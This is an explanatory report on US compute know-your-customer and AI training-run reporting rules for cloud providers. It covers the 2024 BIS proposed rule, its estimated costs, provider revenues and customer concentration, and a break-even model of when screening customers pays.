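# Commercial incentives of cloud providers to enforce compute know-your-customer and reporting rules

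## Cloud computing, customer checks and the reporting of training runs

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computers over the internet. Most developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on these rentals because training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and they cannot afford to build and run their own data center. Since 2021, US presidents and agencies have tried several times to make providers check who their customers are, and at one point to make them report foreign customers who train very large models. Both duties cost money and can drive customers away, so how well a provider would perform them depends partly on how they affect its business.

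### Renting AI compute

"Compute" means computing power. Customers usually rent it through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which they rent processing, storage or networking and run their own software on it. The executive order *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, defines IaaS broadly to include free trials as well as paid services, and part of a shared machine as well as a whole machine dedicated to one customer. The definition does not cover someone who only types questions into a chatbot, because the chatbot's operator has already chosen the software.

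Small customers usually rent on demand. They open an account online, enter payment details, start a machine and pay by the hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a developer who wants thousands of scarce chips has to request them in advance. Developers also want those chips in one cluster, because training depends on fast connections between them. An order of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, so the customer normally negotiates it with the provider's sales team and reserves the cluster for a period. Egan and Heim suspect that providers already do something like an identity check at this stage to make sure they get paid.

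Some users rent cloud capacity through a reseller, a company that buys it from the provider. The provider then knows the reseller but may know nothing about the person running the software. For this reason, Trump's order singled out foreign resellers as a way for hackers to use American servers undetected.

The hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out AI chips alongside ordinary business computing. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Losing one big AI customer is likely to hurt a neocloud more because it has less other business.

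### Checking a customer and reporting a training run

Know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking, is the duty to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before and while serving it. For cloud accounts that foreigners open, Trump's order listed the minimum a provider would have to record: name, national identification number, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit. A provider probably already holds much of this for billing and running the service, so the new work is verifying it.

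Customer checks don't reveal what a customer computes. Reporting rules address this by requiring the provider to tell the government when a customer carries out a specified activity. For AI, that activity is a large training run, meaning a single process of fitting a model to data. Its size is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

A provider can perform one of these duties well and the other badly. It may have a customer's passport and ownership records on file without knowing whether the customer is training a model or only running one. Or it may see an enormous workload without knowing who controls the company that ordered it. The duties also differ in their commercial costs. KYC usually comes at the start, when the customer can still go to a competitor, and it applies to everyone within the rule's scope. Training reports concern a handful of customers who are by then among the provider's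 largest accounts, and they require the provider to give the government information about those customers.

### Why governments turned to the provider

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for halting dangerous training runs, which goes much further than any US rule on cloud customers. The system would use know-your-customer checks, among other tools, to trace who holds computing power. They prefer to trigger intervention with a compute threshold rather than tests of a model's abilities. Tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, whereas a regulator can count operations while training is still under way. They concede that the count is an indirect measure of risk.

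Egan and Heim add reasons specific to renting. An exporter cannot recall a chip once it leaves the country, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large machine. A cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. It also knows how many chip-hours each customer has used, because it bills by the chip-hour, so it can measure usage without reading the customer's code or data. Most large providers are American, so they are subject to US law. But when Egan and Heim wrote, no US rule required a provider to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

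Egan and Heim acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't cover a company that trains models in its own data center, because it has no outside provider to check it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI themselves. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might monitor and keep records of their own use, though they expect the president would need new authority to require this. They also accept that some dangerous models, such as specialized ones relevant to biological or chemical weapons, need too little compute to reach any such threshold.

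### The Egan and Heim proposal

Microsoft's Brad Smith called for KYC in AI in May 2023, as Egan and Heim note in their paper of October 2023. They developed the idea into a design for AI compute, setting out at what point the checks start, what the provider must do, and who enforces the rules.

The reporting threshold is a total number of operations, which the provider estimates by multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented and by each chip's speed. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10²⁵ operations, a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as common in regulatory proposals. Real training does not reach full speed, so this estimate is an upper limit. It can also overstate a training run because it includes the developer's experiments and repeated attempts, which Egan and Heim note may bring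 total usage to two to four times what the actual training used.

Egan and Heim proposed setting the first threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million. A customer would trigger warnings on nearing the threshold, for instance at 50 and 80 percent of it, and would lose access on reaching it without having passed the checks. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a leading developer or about as much.

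That expectation supports Egan and Heim's claim that the scheme would burden industry lightly, because a few rich providers would be checking a few rich customers. The expectation held for 2023. But they also reported that the compute used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year. Better training methods, however, let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim left it to regular government reviews to weigh these two trends. The cost to a provider would depend heavily on where those reviews set the threshold.

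Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the identity of every beneficial owner (anyone who controls the customer or owns a large part of it). It would check these details against official registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for. If the customer planned to rent the compute to someone else, the provider would look into that user as well. The provider would keep checking during the contract, in case usage stopped matching the stated purpose. It would also keep records of the customers it accepted and rejected.

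It would also report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile that the government had drawn up. Egan and Heim suggest several signs:

- a place on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions
- owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- large flows of data to or from such a country
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than today's leading models need

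These reports cover suspicious customers. A well-known developer with clean ownership could train the largest model in the world without appearing in any of them, unless the size of its order stood out. The later US reporting duty applied to the training run itself, so the provider has less to judge about the customer but needs to know more about what the customer is doing.

Egan and Heim ask for a new unit in the Commerce Department, with help from the department's export-control agency, the Treasury's financial-crime office and outside researchers. They doubt that officials would easily spot a provider that runs its checks badly, because the provider understands its own systems much better than a new regulator would. They therefore want real penalties, spot checks on customers and perhaps rewards for employees who report violations. They regard Microsoft's support as useful goodwill, but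 they did not design the scheme to depend on it.

They also conceded that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy might move to providers under looser rules. They proposed that the United States agree on common standards with other governments. Until that happens, a careful provider risks losing those sales.

### Three aims and the revenue each puts at risk

US rulemakers have pursued three different aims with these duties, and it is easy to run them together because the paperwork looks similar.

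The oldest aim of customer checks is to stop foreign hackers from working through American servers. Trump's order describes attackers who rent US infrastructure and move on before investigators can obtain information through legal process. An account used this way can be small and short-lived, and it may look like any other at sign-up. The checks therefore have to cover foreign customers in general, so the revenue at risk is spread across many ordinary accounts. Some of these customers will give up or go elsewhere when a provider asks for identity documents.

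The US government next sought information about large training runs. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to propose that providers report certain dealings with foreign customers, according to the official summary quoted in Visual Compliance's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a rule that combined this duty with the older identity checks. Clifford Chance's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) describes the rule as a measure against hackers that also singles out the training of large AI models. Revenue from such training comes from a few very large contracts. A report does not by itself stop a run, so the provider may keep the money, but a customer who dislikes disclosure can take the whole contract to a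 provider outside the rule.

The remaining aim is to stop companies from restricted countries, above all China, from renting chips they may not buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to serve that demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026, BIS imposed a licence requirement on large rentals of this kind in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

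This aim is the most expensive for a provider that serves such customers, who may be established companies that pay on time and hide nothing. An accurate check on them shows that the provider needs a licence to keep serving them. Some data centers exist largely because of their business. Egan and Heim had argued against a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud, partly because American providers would lose market share. They preferred to monitor usage first and to bar only listed organisations from very large amounts of compute.

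In all of these cases, the government relies on a company that loses a sale whenever it refuses to rent compute to a customer, which may discourage it from looking for reasons to refuse. A rule can make the company collect documents, but it is much harder to make it look further into a customer whose documents are in order. It is also hard for an official to tell afterwards how thoroughly the company looked.

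### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

- **19 January 2021:** President Trump orders the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.
- **24 September 2021:** The department asks the public how to carry out the order, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) recounts.
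- **May 2023:** Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for KYC in AI.
- **July 2023:** A bill in Congress proposes to bar remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau, as Egan and Heim report.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip controls and extends them to more countries.
- **October 2023:** Egan and Heim publish their KYC proposal.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden orders the Commerce Department to propose a reporting duty for cloud providers.
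- **29 January 2024:** BIS publishes the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).
- **29 April 2024:** The period for public comments on the proposal ends.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).
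- **May 2025:** BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warns about rented compute that trains models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- **January 2026:** The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on foreign adversaries' use of cloud services, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports.
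- **15 November 2026:** BIS announces its remote-access rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** The rule takes effect on publication, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

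## What the 2024 US proposed rule would have required

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed on 29 January 2024 would have covered every US person or company, however small, that rents out or resells cloud infrastructure. BIS defined infrastructure broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI. Companies would have had about a year from a final rule to comply.

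Most of the text is about foreign hackers, presumably in part because BIS had largely written the rule before President Biden ordered the reporting duty for AI training. BIS sent the draft to the White House for review on 16 August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, and Biden's order came more than two months later. The AI part leaves much more undecided than the rest.

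### Opening an account

Each provider would have to write and follow its own KYC procedure, called a Customer Identification Program (CIP). It could fit the program to its size, products and risks, as long as it met some minimum requirements. Similar duties already exist in other industries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024), and banks are the obvious model.

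The provider would first collect the contact, payment and IP details listed in President Trump's 2021 order, along with the locations from which the customer would use the service. The order also listed a national identification number, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped it after public comments, concluding that verifying these numbers would be a heavy burden and wasn't necessary to establish identity. BIS says in its explanation that this minimum set of details applies to all applicants, while the draft regulation lists it only for foreign ones. In practice, even under the draft regulation, the provider would have to question every applicant to find out who was foreign.

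US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. A provider would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm an applicant's claim to be a US person and, if the applicant was a company, to check its beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise "substantial control" over it or own at least 25 percent. The rule would not cover the account if the customer and all of these owners were US persons. A Delaware start-up would still be covered if a foreign founder living abroad held 30 percent. BIS asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

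The provider would then have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign owners, using documents, other methods or both. It would have needed "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". This test is forgiving, because a provider that followed a sensible procedure but was fooled by a good forgery would presumably have passed. The provider's safest course would have been to follow a set procedure, whether or not it caught anyone.

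The provider would have to decide in advance when to refuse an account to an applicant it could not verify, when to close an account, and how to help a legitimate customer who had failed the check. The draft is inconsistent about whether customers could use the service before verification is complete. One paragraph calls for verification before the account opens, but a later one allows restricted or closely monitored use while the check continues. BIS asked for comments on whether to permit this. Early access matters most for sales to on-demand customers, who expect to start a machine almost at once.

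### Records, certificates and resellers

The provider would keep a customer's identity records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The records would include a copy or description of each document the provider relied on and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. Only employees who needed the records could see them. The provider would also recheck customers' information periodically and require customers to report new beneficial owners.

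Every year it would certify to the Commerce Department that its program met the standard and that it had updated the program for new products and threats. The certification form also asked for a good deal of business information:

- the number of its customers and employees, and a description of its foreign markets
- a list of all its foreign resellers
- the tools it used to detect malicious activity and large training runs
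- the number of foreign accounts it had not verified, with the date on which it would close each one if verification kept failing

The last item creates an awkward incentive, because a provider with strict checks would have more failures to report than one whose checks passed nearly everyone. An official would need to know how each provider ran its checks to interpret the number.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have demanded a copy of a provider's program within ten days, assessed the provider's compliance and requested an audit. It had not decided whether to require audits of all providers or to approve each program. BIS estimated that reviewing notifications would cost the government $409,200 a year, but the inputs it gave (500 notifications, two officials on each, ten hours per official, $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000. The lower figure would pay for only about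 two full-time reviewers and the higher for about five, in an industry that might include more than a thousand firms.

A US provider could keep a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent identification program. The provider would have to collect the reseller's information and file yearly certificates about it. If evidence emerged that the reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to keep hackers out, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* describes this standard as "actual or constructive knowledge".

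A provider would have had to act only once it received evidence, so a provider that wanted to keep a reseller's sales would have had some incentive not to look for it. The knowledge standard was meant to limit that incentive.

### Reporting a training run

Separately from the identity checks, a provider would have had to report when it knew of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use. The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition of knowledge from export-control law. That definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, which the government can infer from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts.

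BIS gave four examples of how the reporting duty would apply. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In the third, a US company is training a model for a foreign client and the duty arises midway, when the company realises that the model will be more capable than planned. In the last, the machines are in a building that a third company owns, and the company that trains the model has to report rather than the landlord.

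The provider would have to file the report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If BIS asked for more information, the provider would have another 15 days to answer, and the same limit would apply to corrections.

The provider would report the customer's identity, owners, payment details and IP addresses, along with the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and type of AI chip. It would also describe how the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) would be secured, and list any security incidents in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. The draft doesn't specify whether this means the customer's security or the provider's. If it means the customer's,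 the provider would have to ask the customer, who might not want to answer.

BIS estimated that an average report would take 20 minutes. That is plausible for copying an address and payment details out of a billing system, but it seems much too short for estimating the details of a training run that hasn't started or collecting four years of security incident records from another company.

The proposed rule did not specify how large a training run had to be to trigger a report. BIS defined the models covered partly by their ability to help with malicious cyber activity, including writing deceptive messages and disinformation. Almost any capable language model can do some of that, so which runs counted would have depended on technical conditions that the Commerce Department was to set later in interpretive rules and update as the technology changed. BIS suggested that these conditions might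 include a compute threshold. It also asked what warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

A provider reading the proposal could therefore tell roughly what a report would involve, but not whether it would have to file a few reports a year or hundreds. Agencies can usually issue interpretive rules without further public comment, so the provider might also have had little warning of a change.

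In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they recommended that BIS hold back the AI provisions until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. They also wanted a clearer explanation of those provisions.

### Who fell outside the rule

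The proposed rule would not have required cloud providers to report a US developer's training runs, whatever their size, unless the developer was training on behalf of a foreign person. Most leading AI developers in 2024 were American, so the rule would not have covered many of the largest runs.

The boundary is less clear for a US subsidiary of a foreign company. The subsidiary is organised under US law, so it counts as a US person even if its parent makes all the decisions. Its training runs might still have to be reported under the words "for, or on behalf of", but the provider would need to know whom the model was for.

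The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US providers from the rule, because it agreed with commenters who had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond the president's order. A hyperscaler could then apparently serve foreign customers without checking or reporting those customers, as long as a foreign subsidiary owned and operated the data centers. This might not apply if the subsidiary rented its parent's machines and resold the capacity, since it might then count as a foreign reseller.

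This exclusion would have protected much of the hyperscalers' foreign sales. It would have done little for a small US company that served customers worldwide from one data center in Texas. That company would have had to check its foreign customers while competing with foreign providers and the foreign subsidiaries of its largest American rivals.

### Special measures and the exemption

The proposed rule would also have let the Commerce Secretary order US providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts. BIS called these orders special measures. They could apply to a foreign person with a pattern of using or reselling US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or to a whole foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people did so. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have had to consider whether it would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage and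 how far it would harm legitimate business.

A special measure could last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives conflicting start dates. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau says the determination would take effect 30 days after publication. The draft regulation imposes the measure as soon as the Secretary issues the determination, but two paragraphs later it gives providers at least 180 days before they have to act. For a provider with many customers in the country concerned, the difference could be worth months of revenue.

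Such an order would bind all US providers, so none could take on customers that another had to refuse. Those customers could still go to a foreign provider, a risk commenters raised in 2021.

A provider could avoid the identity program by running its own program to deter misuse of its service, called an abuse deterrence program. The provider would identify warning signs, watch for them and respond, for instance by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. It could also decide that a warning sign needed no response. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to oversee its resellers.

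The Secretary would decide on each exemption after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Voluntarily helping with police investigations and belonging to an industry group that shared threat data would both count in a provider's favor. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

The exemption was probably the most attractive part of the proposal for a large provider. Such a provider already has staff who look for hacked accounts and stolen credit cards, because both cost it money, and the exemption would spare it from asking every foreign applicant for identity documents. A small provider would have to build most of this capacity from scratch. An exempt provider would still have to report large AI training runs, even though it might know less about who was behind them.

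### Penalties

The rule's penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

A provider could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the possible penalty would rise with the revenue at stake. A provider that hid a $50 million training contract would risk a penalty of $100 million. For a small account, the $250,000 figure would apply, which is far more than the provider could earn from the account.

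A provider would face these penalties only if it committed a violation and someone noticed. The violations listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal are mostly procedural: having no identification program, missing a certificate or report, making a false statement, or keeping a reseller that has no program. The list does not include giving a hacker access, so the penalties mainly enforce the paperwork. The knowledge standard for training runs goes a little further because deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowing them, but the government would have to prove the avoidance.

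### What the government thought it would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the proposed rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers a core group of cloud providers, to which the high figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

BIS assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. Each check would take an operations manager about 0.33 hours (20 minutes) and cost $39, based on an hourly cost of $118 including benefits and overhead. A firm would spend between $3,894 and $38,940 a year on checking customers. In the low case, BIS expected only 20 of the 25 firms to need a new program, for an industry total of $77,880. In the high case, all 1,837 firms would need one, for a total of $71.5 million.

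| Activity | Low estimate, per year | High estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing the identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Yearly certificates | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on resellers and training runs | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
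| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

These figures spread one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. At 3 percent, the low total is $270,672, the bottom of BIS's published range. In both columns, updating the program document costs more than checking customers.

The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many resellers the rule would reach. The high total comes to about $93,000 per firm, which is negligible for a hyperscaler, but the account numbers must be too low for a company of that size. BIS observes that four large providers dominate the market, and Amazon Web Services advertises millions of customers. That count includes existing and domestic customers, but a company that large almost certainly opens far more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year. If it opened a million, BIS's rate would put the cost at $39 million and the work at 330,000 hours, or about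 165 full-time employees.

A large provider would probably automate much of this work, but BIS's estimate includes nothing for buying or building identity software, or for the secure storage that the rule would have required. BIS assumed that one operations manager would write the whole program in two weeks, and it included no time for engineers or lawyers. It counted only new accounts, although its explanation also mentions collecting data from existing customers. It also allowed the same 20 minutes whether the applicant was one person or a company with several foreign owners.

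The $39 cost per check matters most for the smallest customers. The proposed rule covered free trials, and if a foreign student tried a service and then spent $20, checking him would cost the provider more than he brought in.

The larger omission is lost business. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the cost of staff time spent on compliance, but not the cost of losing customers who abandon an application, move to a foreign provider or refuse to have their training reported. It assumed that foreign resellers would comply, so it predicted no lost reseller sales. Its total therefore gives little idea of what the rule would have cost a provider whose foreign customers had alternatives, since losing one large AI customer could cost more than the entire high estimate. The bureau also could not quantify the benefits of stopping attacks.

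### What became of the proposal

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that the proposal had "fatal flaws". The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule by the time President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order of October 2023. The training reports and the requirement that foreign resellers identify their customers both came from that order, so the Commerce Department was no longer instructed to impose them. A future administration that wanted training reports from cloud providers would probably start with a new order.

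The identity checks, the special measures and the exemption came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. Chemical Facility Security News noted in 2021 that Biden did not include it among the Trump orders he revoked on taking office. Trump's revocations of January 2025 did not include it either, and it appears to remain in force. The order gave the Department 180 days, until July 2021, to propose a rule, and the Department missed that deadline by two and a half years.

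AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. It is unclear whether the Department of Commerce still intends to finish the rule. The Department's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) groups pending rules by stage, with a separate group for long-term actions. The Department does not expect to act on rules in that group within 12 months, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

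BIS has since approached customer checks through export controls. Its remote-access rule of November 2026, a separate rulemaking, places the first demand for information on chip exporters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the KYC checks that a foreign data center carries out on its own customers. An exporter that cannot get enough information must resolve the problem before shipping.

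## What a provider gains and loses by screening customers

The government's estimate of the 2024 proposal's cost left out the customers a provider would lose. That loss depends on how much the provider earns from a contract and whether it can rent the same chips to someone else. In late 2026 the large providers were earning a great deal from cloud customers, and several said demand exceeded their supply of chips.

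### Revenue, margins and backlog

Amazon Web Services (AWS) earned $17.8 billion in operating income (profit before interest and tax) on revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026). Google Cloud earned $11.12 billion in operating income on revenue that had doubled in a year to $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

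Microsoft is harder to compare because the nearest profit figure for Azure covers a segment that also sells Microsoft 365 to businesses. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) gives that segment's operating income as $40.56 billion. Microsoft did publish Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time that quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The $63.9 billion of "Microsoft Cloud" revenue in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* also covers more than Azure.

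Oracle's reported profit covers the whole company, which still sells a lot of ordinary software (Oracle, 2026). CoreWeave does little except rent out AI computing, so its accounts give the clearest view of how profitable that business is on its own. It lost money because its $207 million of operating income did not cover the $846 million it owed in interest (CoreWeave, 2026).

| Business | Revenue in the quarter | Operating margin | Backlog |
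|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 53% (whole segment) | $677 billion (all commercial contracts) |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 36% | no comparable figure |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | $7.4 billion | 35% (whole company) | $664 billion (whole company) |
| CoreWeave | $3.7 billion | 6% | $132.5 billion |

Oracle's quarter ended on 31 August and the others' on 30 September. Backlog is revenue that customers have committed to but the provider has not yet earned. The AWS figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with analysts. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) mentions $1.08 trillion of commitments for Alphabet running past 2031. The table leaves these out because they may include money that Alphabet owes to others.

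At current sales rates, AWS would take about three years to work through its backlog and CoreWeave about nine. Oracle expects to turn half of its backlog into revenue within 36 months, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*. A provider that has already sold years of capacity can be selective about new customers. Dropping a doubtful customer who is already in the backlog is harder, because the provider has probably ordered chips and borrowed money based on that contract.

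### More buyers than chips

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast, 鲍 reports. Oracle had 97.9 percent of its GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) in use. Its chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said that when GPU contracts came up for renewal in its first quarter, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity at 20 percent above the old price (Constellation Research, *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). Most of those chips were at least four years old. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but had chosen to hold some back (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026).

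Executives like to tell investors that demand is strong, but prices are better evidence because a company with idle machines would struggle to raise them sharply. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter, for a total increase of 37.5 percent, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave also reported that rental prices for two older generations of chips, Ampere and Hopper, had risen by 30 to 50 percent since the previous quarter.

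The shortage may not last. CoreWeave's shares had fallen about 42 percent in the month before those results, partly because investors worried that spending on AI was slowing. Supply is also growing quickly. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers in little more than a quarter.

### A few customers, some of them part-owned

Much of the demand comes from a handful of AI developers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, according to a company filing reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That sum can't be compared directly with Azure's $33.2 billion because it combines cloud bills with payments under a revenue-sharing deal, and Microsoft did not separate them. An analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) suggests that OpenAI supplied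 roughly 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue.

The backlogs look similarly concentrated, though outsiders can't calculate each customer's exact share. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. That would be 37 percent of Microsoft's backlog if OpenAI had used none of it, but OpenAI has surely used some. Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026) lists OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, AMD and SpaceX's AI business among the customers in Oracle's backlog. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. If that contract still stands in full, it accounts for up to 45 percent of Oracle's backlog.

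OpenAI is also a customer of AWS and CoreWeave, and an April 2026 agreement allows it to use cloud providers other than Microsoft. A provider that annoyed OpenAI with intrusive questions could therefore lose the next order to a competitor where OpenAI already has an account.

Identity checks are still inexpensive for the biggest contracts. Oracle already knows the identity of OpenAI, which trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. The customers that would take real effort to check are smaller, newer or foreign, and they probably make up a modest part of these backlogs. Concentration matters much more for reporting and for cutting a customer off, because the provider must then act against a company that supplies a large part of its income.

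Some cloud providers own part of a leading AI developer. Microsoft held 24 percent of OpenAI in September 2026, down from 25 percent in June, according to Infobae. Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Google also owns part of Anthropic. Its stake was 14 percent in March 2025, according to The New York Times, but later funding rounds have probably changed that.

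A provider that owns a stake in a customer has more money to lose by acting against it. If a provider suspends a training run and the developer loses $1 billion in value as a result, a 24 percent owner loses $240 million on its shares, in addition to the lost rent. Microsoft is also a creditor of OpenAI, which owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September. A stake can also favor enforcement, because an investor knows more about a company than a provider that only rents it computing power, and would suffer if the company caused a disaster. But the loss from a possible disaster is less immediate and harder to calculate than the $240 million.

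### When screening pays

A simple condition can describe the provider's choice. Take a provider that can either check everyone who applies for a certain type of contract or serve them all unchecked. It comes out ahead by screening if

**b · p · (F + L) > c + (b + e) · (1 − s) · m · R**

where:

- *b* is the share of applicants whom the rule bars
- *e* is the share who are lawful but whom the provider loses, because the paperwork puts them off or the check wrongly flags them
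- *p* is the chance of punishment for serving a barred customer
- *F* is the fine, and *L* is any other loss that comes with it, such as cancelled contracts
- *c* is the cost of one check
- *s* is the share of the freed capacity that the provider rents to someone else
- *m* is the profit margin, and *R* is the value of the contract

A provider that screens customers gains by avoiding punishment, measured as an average over all applicants. It loses the cost of the check plus the profit on every customer it turns away or scares off, minus what it earns by renting the machines they would have used to others.

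The easiest case is a customer the provider already knows to be barred. The provider has nothing left to check and no lawful customer to lose, so *b* is 1 and both *c* and *e* are zero. Suppose the contract is worth $100 million with a 30 percent margin, the fine is twice the contract value, the ceiling for large transactions in the 2024 proposal, and there are no other losses. Refusing the customer costs $30 million in profit, while serving it costs $200 million multiplied by the chance of punishment. Refusing therefore loses less money once that chance exceeds 15 percent.

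If the provider can re-let 90 percent of the capacity, refusal costs only $3 million and the break-even chance falls to 1.5 percent. For a one-year contract, re-letting 90 percent means the machines stand empty for about five weeks, which seems, if anything, too long an estimate when buyers are queuing.

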